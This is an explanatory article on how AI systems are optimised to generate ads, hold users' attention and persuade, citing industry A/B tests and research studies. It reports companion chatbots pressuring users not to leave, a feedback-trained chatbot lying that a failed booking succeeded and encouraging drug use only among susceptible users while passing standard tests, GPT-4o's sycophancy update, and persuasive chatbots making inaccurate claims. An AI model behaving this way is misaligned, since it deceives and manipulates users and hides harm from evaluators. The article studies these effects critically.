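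This version beat the human titles, raising click-through rates by 1.11 per cent and revenue per thousand views by 1.02 per cent, both in relative terms. The two companies' results are not directly comparable, because a product title leaves less room for persuasion than a Facebook ad. But the early failure shows why AdLlama's 6.7 per cent advantage over another AI model is weak evidence of how it compares with people.

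The gap is larger for images, though the measure is more subjective. *Can AI Design a Better Ad?* (Miller, 2026) describes experiments that Mark Heitmann, Tijmen Jansen, Martin Reisenbichler and David Schweidel published in the *Journal of Marketing*. The researchers collected car ads, removed the text, and asked people to rate how well each attracted attention, created interest and desire, and made them consider buying the car. They used the top-rated ads to further train the image generator Stable Diffusion, then had it produce ads for the Polestar 3, a car too new to appear in the standard model's training data.

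On a seven-point scale, the generated ads averaged 4.55 and real car ads averaged 3.79, and 47 of the 50 generated ads scored above the average real one. Attractiveness alone did not explain the difference, because even the real ads that an automated measure rated most attractive scored lower than the generated ones. The best real ad scored higher than the average generated ad but slightly lower than the best generated ad. These are survey ratings, so they do not show whether anyone would have bought the car.

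According to Miller, the generated ads did less well when a product needed to stand out through surprise. That fits the generator's training, in which it learned what successful ads have in common. Jiang and colleagues raise a similar concern about text, noting that improving performance may reduce creativity and that a platform also needs variety among its ads. If every advertiser used the same model, each could gain clicks over its rivals at first, then lose the gain as the ads became more alike. Ten-week tests that change only some advertisers' texts cannot detect this effect.

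### From a predicted interest to a video

Meta and Alibaba write texts for everyone who might see an ad. Kuaishou's Recommendation-as-Generation, described in June 2026, goes further by starting from what one viewer seems to want. (Whether fitting a message to the individual makes it more persuasive is a separate question, which experiments on personalised ads address.)

Cheng and colleagues represent videos as codes that both a recommender and a video generator can use. One model writes two descriptions of each existing video, one of its content and one of its style, including rhythm and atmosphere. A second model turns the video and each description into a long list of numbers, and its training penalises overlap between the content list and the style list. The software then compresses each list into a few code numbers, each chosen from 8,192 possibilities.

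The compression works in steps, each coding what the previous one left over. Suppose the number to code is 7.3 and the first options are 0, 5 and 10. The nearest is 5, which leaves 2.3. If the next options are −2, 0 and 2, the nearest is 2, so the two choices together stand for 7, with an error of 0.3. Kuaishou's software does this with lists of numbers instead of single ones. Separating content from style reduced collisions, in which different videos get the same code, from 18.24 per cent of codes under an earlier method to 2.62 per cent.

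Kuaishou's recommender takes the viewer's age, gender, region, device type and past behaviour, and predicts, one number at a time, the code of a video that would suit them. An ordinary system would then look up the nearest existing video, but Kuaishou's passes the code to a language model, which turns it into instructions for each shot, such as scene composition, camera movement and pace. The model learned to produce these instructions from the codes alone, using scripts that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had written for existing videos. For an ad, the model also receives information about the product.

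Three AI agents then make the video. One plans the scenes, one adds speech and music to match them, and one adds subtitles, transitions and a call to action, such as an invitation to buy. All three are the same language model with different prompts, and they use separate generators for the footage and sound. They can review and revise their work up to twice. In Cheng and colleagues' example, the viewer is a woman aged 25 to 34 who is interested in baby care and good-value shopping, and the ad is built around those tastes.

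In the A/B test, this system earned 1.87 per cent more revenue than the company's existing generative recommender. Replacing an older kind of recommender with the generative one had raised revenue by 3.5 per cent. The new codes brought the gain over the older recommender to 4.5 per cent, and generated video, together with the new reward training, brought it to 5.5 per cent. Kuaishou has therefore gained more than four times as much from choosing better among existing videos as from adding generated ones. Cheng and colleagues give no margin of error and do not say how long the test ran.

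### What the reward counts

Kuaishou's reward gives priority to the user's reaction and treats quality and interest match as minimum standards:

R = F − λ₁ × max(0, m₁ − interest match) − λ₂ × max(0, m₂ − quality)

F is user feedback, both real and predicted. The minimum standards are m₁ and m₂, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of the penalty for missing them. Because of the "max(0, …)", a video above the minimum gets no penalty and no bonus. Suppose the minimum for quality is 0.7, its weight is 4, and two videos both meet the minimum for matching the viewer's interests. A video with feedback of 5.0 and quality of 0.5 scores 5.0 − 4 × 0.2 = 4.2, so it ranks below one that meets the quality minimum and has feedback of 4.5. If its feedback were 6.0, it would score 5.2 and rank first. To keep low-quality videos from winning this way too often, the software raises the weight on a standard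 while videos keep missing it.

The name "interest match" could mislead, because it measures whether the script and the finished video correspond to the predicted code, which is a guess about the viewer's tastes, and not whether the product would be good for her. The reward counts a purchase as a success even if the woman in the example can't afford the product, doesn't need it, or regrets buying it a month later. It also doesn't separately reward accurate claims about the product. "Quality" covers how the pictures look, how well sound and effects fit them, and whether the movement is smooth.

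Cheng and colleagues evaluated the finished videos in other ways, but again from the advertiser's point of view. Three AI models scored the videos on criteria that rewarded opening hooks based on suspense or a "pain-point" and calls to action that conveyed urgency. The 20 people who compared videos included engineers, product managers and advertising clients. They preferred the agents' videos in 52.9 per cent of comparisons and those from a fixed production process in 34.4 per cent.

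AdLlama's objective is even narrower, since it contains only predicted clicks, drift and length, but an advertiser reads each text before it runs. A system that makes a different video for each kind of viewer would produce far too many videos for anyone to check this way.

*NextAds* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes automating the checking, in a design for personalised video ads that uses four AI agents. The Director studies the viewer and plans the ad, the Producer makes it, the Verifier checks it, and the Reflector uses the checks and the viewer's reactions to revise the plan. The Verifier would reject ads that contain deceptive patterns, reveal sensitive personal information or use someone's likeness without permission. But the system would also keep a profile of each viewer's unspoken needs and how they make decisions, such as how sensitive they are to price, and learn which approaches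 work on them. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this could amount to undue influence.

They also propose telling a story across several ads. In a series for an espresso machine, the first ad might show someone waiting for coffee on a rushed weekday morning, the next a cosy routine at home, another a weekend brunch, and only the last would push the product. If the viewer swiped away early, the next ad would open faster. Ads could also be hidden inside other content. In one demonstration, a video about spicy hotpot leads into a segment on refreshment and then returns to the food.

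The evidence for NextAds is thin so far. Xu and colleagues tested the Director and Producer, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and Sora 2, on 250 user-product pairs for each of two tasks, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash score the results from 0 to 10. In the stand-alone task, personalised ads scored 7.12 for matching the user's preferred style and generic ads scored 1.77, as expected, since the generic ads used no information about the user. For ads inserted into another video, the fit with that video rose from 3.89 to 8.67, but fidelity to the product fell from 9.58 to 7.89 and variety among one user's ads fell from 9.64 to 2.80. One kind of failure was that an Adidas ad for a Nike fan could include shapes like Nike's logo. No viewers took part, so the study did not test whether such ads would sell anything.

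### Three minutes per video

NextAds assumes that an ad can change between one viewing and the next. Kuaishou's live system needs about three minutes to make a video. To have a new one ready each time a viewer swipes, if they swipe every 15 seconds, the system would have to work about 12 times faster. Changing a video in response to the viewer while it plays would require even faster generation.

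Kuaishou avoids the wait by drawing on its store of finished videos. If the store has the right subject in the wrong style, the system shows the viewer that video at once and adds the missing style to the queue, which puts the styles in greatest demand first. Storage also lets the system reuse each video for everyone whose predicted code matches it. The system is therefore less personal than its name suggests, because many viewers can share a code. Cheng and colleagues plan to speed up the agents, partly by training smaller models to imitate larger ones.

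Xu and colleagues treat the delay as an open research problem and suggest three ways around it. A platform could predict which ads it will need and make them in advance, much as Kuaishou does. It could generate an ad only when the expected gain exceeds the cost of computing, and show an existing one otherwise. Or it could play a prepared opening while it generates the rest in response to the viewer's reactions. This third method, which they call streaming generation, would come closest to optimising a video in real time, since the ending could depend on how the viewer responded to the beginning. The reactions could include signals other than swipes, such as brain signals, which researchers have used to guide image generation in laboratory experiments.

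A language model can write a sentence about as fast as a person reads it, so generation speed doesn't limit text as it does video. The limit on video comes from computing power and may not last. The shortage of reliable feedback is harder to remove. A platform that makes a million different videos instead of a hundred spreads the same viewers over many more items, so each video collects fewer clicks, and Alibaba's results show how little a model learns from products with few views. A system that fits its content more closely to each person must therefore rely more on predictions and less on measured reactions.

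### Feeds made of AI video

Meta and OpenAI have both built feeds that contain only AI-generated videos. These are simpler than Kuaishou's system. People make the clips by typing prompts, and a viewer's reactions can change which clips come next but don't trigger new ones.

Meta launched its feed, Vibes, inside the Meta AI app in September 2025, where users can scroll through, share and remix clips. By February 2026 the company was testing Vibes as a separate app, according to eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone ‘Vibes’ App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* (2026). Meta also told investors that the amount of content people generated in the Meta AI app had tripled in a year. Social Media Today's *Do you want to scroll through an endless feed* points out that this comparison favours Vibes, because a year earlier users had no easy way to make such videos. The figure also counts videos made and doesn't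 measure how long anyone watched.

Dorn (2025) criticised Vibes in *Doomscrolling on Vibes, Meta's new AI slop feed*, but Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption* called the feed "genuinely compelling". The Stratechery writer soon tired of Sora, and explains the two reactions with the rule of thumb that 90 per cent of users only consume content, 9 per cent edit or share it and 1 per cent create it. On this view, Meta built Vibes for the 90 per cent and OpenAI built Sora for the 9 per cent.

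OpenAI announced the Sora app on September 30, 2025. Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) describes it as an attempt to win some of the attention, and possibly the advertising money, that short videos bring to TikTok, YouTube and Meta. The app went viral that autumn, but OpenAI announced its closure the following March. The app and website shut on April 26, 2026, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, which gives September 24 as the date when access ends for outside developers.

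Sora's closure is weak evidence that people don't want to watch AI video. CBS News' *OpenAI pulls the plug on its Sora AI video app* reports that the app's popularity was waning, but OpenAI said it needed to focus as demand for computing power grew. Both may be true. OpenAI's explanation is plausible because every new clip on Sora used the company's processors, whereas TikTok's users film their videos at their own expense.

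Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said he had become "addicted" to TikTok while researching it for Sora, once scrolling for three hours on a Saturday, and had deleted the app. According to the full headline of *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI closed Sora for the same reason, but the article's summary attributes the closure to the computing power Sora required.

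Sora may return in another form. In October 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI was negotiating to hand the model to a start-up whose founders include the film producer Jeffrey Katzenberg and Bill Peebles, who used to lead research on Sora. According to a Chinese summary of that report, *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora* (杨, 2026), the two sides had not agreed terms, and the start-up planned to sell Sora as a tool for professional film-makers.

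## How are chatbots trained to hold attention or persuade?

People answer a chatbot in words, rather than just clicking or not clicking as they do with an ad. One way software can use those answers is to adapt its next reply. If Marta writes that she has tried twice to straighten her wheel and wants to throw it in a canal, the chatbot can respond to her frustration. This adjustment ends with the conversation unless the app has a memory feature that carries notes into later ones.

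The company trains the chatbot on many past conversations at once. It marks each reply according to what happened afterwards and adjusts the model to make replies like the successful ones more common, so Marta's conversation slightly changes how the chatbot answers everybody. The company decides what counts as success, which might be that the user kept typing, came back the next day, pressed a thumbs-up button or changed their mind.

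A company can also train a reward model on past conversations, then use it in new ones to choose among several replies the chatbot has drafted. Chai Research, which runs a companion app, did this to hold users' attention. Academic and government researchers later used the same method to change political opinions.

### Rewarding continued use

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai tried to make the chatbots on its app more engaging. The chatbots play friends, mentors or fictional characters. They ran on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that is primitive by today's standards. Chai had trained it further on novels, because training it on ordinary dialogue made it bland.

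Chai labelled replies using the app's logs to avoid paying people to judge them. In one version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent at least two more messages after it. In a conversation with ten replies, the first eight therefore counted as engaging and the last two did not, regardless of their content. Chai trained a reward model, about a fiftieth of the chatbot's size, to predict this label from the recent conversation and the proposed reply. For each user message, the chatbot drafted four replies and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest.

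Another label came from the button that asks the chatbot for a different reply. Chai compared the labels in a 30-day A/B test on new users:

| Reward model favours replies after which users… | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| don't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These changes are relative to having no reward model, and the retention figures have margins of about 4.5 points either way. Even so, the replies that prolonged conversations most do not seem to be the ones that brought people back.

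Drafting 16 replies instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 13.6 per cent but quadrupled the computing cost. Deliberately delaying replies by one second shortened conversations by 3 per cent. The paper is unfinished in places, with an "X" where a number should be, but its retention tests used groups of at least 10,000 people and measured their behaviour on a live app.

Irvine and colleagues reason that people will talk for longer to a chatbot they find captivating. People also keep typing for other reasons, so a long conversation doesn't prove that they find the chatbot captivating.

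### Companions that resist a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 conversations, 200 on each of six apps. After four exchanges, GPT-4o said goodbye, and two of the researchers classified the app's reply.

On five of the apps, an average of 37.4 per cent of answers put emotional pressure on the user to stay. In these answers, the chatbot complained that the user was leaving too soon, implied that it would suffer, or described physically holding the user back. The rate was 59 per cent on PolyBuzz, 57 on Talkie, 31 on Replika, 26.5 on Character.ai and 13.5 on Chai. Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, gave no such answers.

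The audit cannot show where the behaviour came from. Training on continued use would encourage it, yet Chai, which had publicly reported using such training, had the lowest rate of the five. The chatbots may equally have picked up the behaviour from fiction, or from instructions to play a possessive character. Many conversations also end without a goodbye. In three collections of conversations with people, 11.5 to 23.2 per cent contained one, though the share passed half in very long conversations.

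De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 1,161 people, who each talked to a chatbot called Jessie for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a neutral farewell or one of five replies that pressed them to stay. After the neutral farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When Jessie said it had "one more thing" to say before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. All five tactics had some effect, and even Jessie's plea that it existed solely for the user kept people there for 42 seconds.

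People sent the extra messages out of curiosity when the chatbot promised one more thing, and out of anger when its answers were pushier. Enjoyment and guilt did not explain the effect. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued, about three quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43 per cent answered politely, some of them reassuring the software. Chai's label would count a chatbot's reply as a success whenever two more messages followed, even if they came from someone trying to leave.

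This experiment measured at most ten extra minutes after a single paid session. In another experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to abandon the app and speak badly of it, especially when the chatbot sounded coercive or needy. A company that optimises for retention over a month therefore has reason to avoid the crudest tactics, but less reason to avoid the curiosity hook, which kept people chatting longest and drew a negative reaction from only 4 per cent of those whose replies the researchers classified.

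### Learning to please, and whom to please

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated what could go wrong when a chatbot is trained on feedback such as a thumbs-up. This looks like a safer signal than continued typing because the user gives it deliberately. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and supplied the feedback. After each batch of conversations, training made approved replies more likely and rejected ones less likely.

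In one scenario, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but its booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Simulated users tended to react badly when told of an error, so the chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, users described a temptation such as drug use and approved of replies that encouraged it, and within a few rounds of training the chatbot was giving such replies.

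Real users would not all reward such advice, so the researchers made only some of their simulated users susceptible. Even when just 2 per cent were, the chatbot learned to give harmful encouragement to those users and sensible advice to the rest. To see why, suppose 98 users in 100 approve only of caution and two approve only of encouragement. Cautioning everyone gets 98 approvals, while treating the groups differently gets 100. The extra gain is small, but the reward includes no penalty for it. The chatbot needs only a clue to which group a user belongs to, which here came from a description of the user's character. The result held even when the description did not call the susceptible users gullible.

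Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original, presumably because the test questions lacked the clues that triggered the behaviour. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, it stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

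All the users were simulated, and the researchers chose to include susceptible ones, so the experiment does not measure how common such users are. Williams and colleagues cite a concurrent experiment by Wen and others in which training on human evaluators' feedback led models to mislead the evaluators about factual and coding questions. That failure was milder and did not involve singling out vulnerable people.

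### The GPT-4o update

Five months later, OpenAI ran into a related problem with real users. On April 25, 2025, it finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, markedly more sycophantic, meaning inclined to flatter and agree. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

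OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's rules and liked by users. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can change which answer scores highest. In an invented example, a candid reply scores 0.8 on the existing signals and 0.5 on predicted approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The candid reply scores higher on the existing signals alone. If approval gets equal weight, the flattering reply scores higher, by 1.5 to 1.3, and it would do so at any weight above half that of the existing signals.

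The update combined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with changes to how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

OpenAI did not catch the problem before release. It had no test for sycophancy, and the small group of users in its A/B test seemed to like the new version. This was weak evidence, because the A/B test relied partly on the same kind of clicks as the training. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the metrics and released it. By Sunday, two days after the release, the company could see something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version.

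OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the A/B test results look good. It still finds thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

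The flattery was so obvious that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. A model that behaved this way with only one user in 50, as in the simulation, might have stayed in use much longer.

### A reward model for persuasion

A company that trains a chatbot to win approval may unintentionally teach it to flatter. Training can also target persuasion explicitly, as Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a July preprint that *Science* published in December. The study, which preceded the petition experiments by the same lead author, involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a chatbot that argued for it, and then rated it again.

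To build the reward model, the researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations and records of how far each person's opinion had moved. The model learned to read a conversation up to a given point and predict how persuasive the whole conversation would be. In new conversations, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn. The reward model scored each draft, and the participant saw the one with the highest score. The process then repeated with the participant's answer added to the text. In a typical conversation of seven turns, the chatbot would write at least 84 replies and discard all but seven.

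This method is the same as Chai's except for the label, and neither changes the chatbot's own parameters. The researchers also tried changing the parameters, by training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations.

Because they randomly assigned people to different models, training methods and instructions, Hackenburg and colleagues could estimate separate effects on opinions and on the share of the chatbot's factual claims that were accurate. All the figures in this table are in percentage points:

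| Change | Opinion shift | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | +1.59 | higher among models with the same later training |
| Persuasion reward model (Llama models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Persuasion reward model (commercial models) | +0.63 | – |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.26, possibly chance | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
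| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.29 | −16 for the March GPT-4o |
| Information about the participant | +0.43 | – |

The reward model raised the persuasive effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could use such methods to build highly persuasive chatbots and avoid the safeguards on the largest commercial models. Their version relied on large companies, since Meta made Llama and the reward model was a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The method did less for commercial models, perhaps because their 12 or 20 drafts were so similar that the reward model had little to choose from.

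The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size. OpenAI's later training made more difference to persuasiveness than the study's own reward model did, and more than the predicted gain from using 100 times as much computing power (3.19 points). OpenAI does not publish the details of that training, so the study could not identify which part was responsible. Nothing in the study suggests that OpenAI was trying to make the model more persuasive.

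Personalisation had the smallest effect of the methods that worked and never added more than a point, though other experiments have tested it in other settings.

### Why persuasion cost accuracy

The chatbots persuaded mainly by supplying information. Each additional factual claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points, and a chatbot told to rely on evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling stories or appealing to the person's moral values worked less well. In the petition experiments, however, evidence had no such advantage in getting people to sign. Because chatbots can produce facts faster than any human speaker, Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that chatbots might outdo even elite persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* later found that they did.

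More claims also meant more errors. With the evidence instruction, the March version of GPT-4o made over 25 claims per conversation, of which 62 per cent were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than ten, of which 78 per cent were accurate. Another AI model with web search checked the claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample (a correlation of 0.84).

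The evidence suggests that the falsehoods were not what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, its claims became less accurate and it was, if anything, slightly less persuasive. Across the study, inaccurate claims gave no extra advantage once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The errors seem to be a by-product of producing so many claims. The reward model would not have penalised them, because it predicted only how far opinions would move.

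Combining the most effective conditions gave a shift of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had initially disagreed. Nearly 30 per cent of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. A month after the first experiment, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's original effect remained.

Participants averaged seven turns, though they needed only two to be paid, which suggests they had some interest in the conversation. But like the people in the petition experiments, they had already signed up for a study. A campaign would have to attract people first, so it might want to optimise for attention as well as persuasion.

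### What assistants are optimised for

Companion apps sell the conversation itself, whereas general assistants such as ChatGPT sell help with tasks. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that the company does not aim to hold people's attention and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. That August, OpenAI began showing users reminders to take a break during long sessions. It also said that after the GPT-4o episode it had changed how it used feedback, giving more weight to long-term usefulness.

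In the same statement, OpenAI says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which is close to Chai's measure of retention. OpenAI treats a return visit as evidence that ChatGPT was useful. This is probably true of someone who comes back for help with another spreadsheet, but a lonely person who comes back every evening for agreement is counted in the same way. OpenAI tracks return visits but does not list retention among the reward signals it uses in training. However, its A/B tests include usage patterns, so retention could still influence which version of a model it releases.

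In August 2025, OpenAI argued that its interests matched its users' because people who found ChatGPT helpful would pay to subscribe. The company began showing ads in February 2026.

### Advertising inside ChatGPT

By the end of August 2026, ads in ChatGPT were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). That is about 0.5 per cent of Meta's advertising revenue in 2025. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* puts the ads' reach in October at 89 countries, and reports more than 100,000 advertisers so far and 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users.

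The software that picks ChatGPT's ads runs separately from the model that writes the answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that this software turns the conversation into search queries and lists of numbers, then looks for ads with similar lists, much as X's software finds candidate posts. A language model also reads the conversation and suggests ads. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* says the system selects ads by their expected relevance and results. The system considers what the user seems to want, the wording of the ad, the page it links to and the advertiser's hints about suitable conversations. If the user has personalisation switched on, it can also use their wider ChatGPT activity.

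If Marta asks how to straighten a wheel, she could get an ordinary answer and a labelled ad for a spoke key. OpenAI promises that ads do not influence the answers. Users of the free version can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

Advertisers pay for views or clicks, and they can send purchase records to OpenAI, which completes the feedback loop. The early results come from OpenAI's partners. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that WeightWatchers paid 15.3 per cent less for each customer credited to ChatGPT ads than for each one credited to its search ads. Some of these customers might have signed up without seeing the ads. OpenAI is exploring experiments that compare regions, which would better estimate how many sales the ads cause.

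MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) reports that OpenAI can now also automatically change an advertiser's headlines, resize images and translate text to make an ad more relevant. In September, OpenAI started testing "Sponsored Agents", described in its *Reimagining advertising with AI*, which let a user who clicks on an ad talk to a chatbot sponsored by the business. The promise about independent answers covers ChatGPT's own replies, not those of a sponsored agent. These conversations could also supply the many exchanges with recorded outcomes that the persuasion reward model needed, though OpenAI has not announced any plan to train on them in that way.

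OpenAI says that its system checks whether a conversation is suitable for ads and helps keep them away from emotionally vulnerable users. Its *Ad policies* list grief, loneliness, relationship distress and serious financial hardship as examples of vulnerability. To do this, the software has to recognise from someone's messages that they are vulnerable. The chatbot in Williams and colleagues' simulation learned to make much the same distinction and used it to choose which users to exploit.

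## How far can AI conversation change attitudes?

Hackenburg and colleagues found that a chatbot built for persuasion can move opinions by 15.9 points on a 100-point scale. That figure is hard to judge by itself, because a skilled human might do as well with the same person in the same few minutes. Kobi Hackenburg and another team, from Oxford University, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and elsewhere, therefore compared AI with people who persuade for sport or for a living. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports the results of their four preregistered experiments, which covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

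### AI against champion debaters

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100. Software then matched each participant with an AI model, a human persuader or, in the control group, a chatbot that discussed a non-political topic. They chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes, then rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person. The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence.

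The best human persuaders in each group could win prizes of up to £1,000, except the random laypeople, who competed for £10 bonuses. To find talented amateurs, the researchers ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 people and kept roughly the top tenth. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten proposals they expected to argue best. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations.

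| Human persuaders | Preparation | Opinion shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | none | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | issues sent a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 tournament winners | about 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, coached | about 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

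The coaching tool let the debaters chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person. At any point in an old transcript, they could also look up what the AI would have written instead. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their gain of 1.0 point could easily be chance. (The coached debaters' gap in the table uses only the AI conversations from the same experiment. Measured that way, the gap before coaching was 6.0 points.)

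Even the most persuasive of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments moved opinions by an estimated 9.9 points, 4 points less than the AI. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

The rules handicapped the humans in some ways. They could not paste in prepared answers or type while waiting for a reply, and they had to argue with strangers in writing. A friend, a doctor or a politician might be more persuasive in person.

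### How much of the lead is volume

The debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to send one. The AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. To test whether length and speed explained the AI's lead, the researchers added a version that waited about 92 seconds before replying and wrote about 55 words per message.

The slowed-down AI moved opinions no more than the coached debaters did (difference 0.0 points, 95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). It moved them 4.2 points less than the unrestricted AI, although people talked to both versions for about the same number of turns. The AI's lead over the best humans therefore seems to depend on how much it can write in the time available.

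Hackenburg's team thinks the facts are the most important part of what the AI writes. Slowing the AI cut the number of checkable claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how persuasive the groups were.

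The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54 per cent, which implies a total of about 4.6. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many but was no more persuasive. The debaters' claims were evidently more persuasive on average, perhaps because they chose ones that suited the person. The restriction also changed speed and length together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Long, instant messages may work partly because they leave readers less time to think of objections.

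Participants were poor judges of whether the claims were true. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also associated with feeling that they had learned a lot, as strongly as accurate claims were.

### Voters and campaign advertisements

Opinions about a single policy are probably easier to change than the choice of a president. Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbot persuasion on voters before the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the American sample included 2,306 people, who all knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. The chatbot was randomly assigned to argue for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump over three rounds of messages.

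The conversations raised support for the chatbot's candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary that *Nature* printed alongside the study. Trump supporters moved almost 4 points towards Harris, and Harris supporters moved a little over 2 towards Trump, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. Brewminate reports shifts of about ten points in Canada and Poland. An experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs also produced shifts of ten points or more. The shifts between Trump and Harris were probably smaller because most Americans had been hearing about Trump for years, so a few minutes of argument added less.

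Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising changes vote choice by less than one percentage point, so even 2 or 3 points looks large by comparison. But those points measure ratings rather than votes, and a Trump supporter who goes from 20 to 24 on a scale of support for Harris still votes for Trump. In all three countries, the chatbots' factual claims were also less reliable when they argued for right-leaning candidates, even though the researchers had told them to be truthful.

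Testing chatbots and advertisements in the same experiment gives a fairer comparison. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with standard campaign practice and found no significant difference in persuasion. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) then tested newer models on 19,145 people. Some participants watched a 30 to 60 second video of a person arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Others discussed the idea with one of four AI models.

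The video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. All four chatbots did better than the video, with gains from 18.8 points for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4. For a second issue, the minimum wage, a technical fault left the video blank, so Chen, Kalla and Le used an estimate from their earlier survey, adjusted to the new sample. On that basis, the estimated gains were 5.9 points for the video and 13.6 for the chatbots.

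The study tested seven models, but the three newest were never compared with an advertisement, so the direct comparison rests on four models, one issue and one video. The chatbots also had the advantage of volume again, writing a median of 614 words per conversation, several times what anyone could say in a minute.

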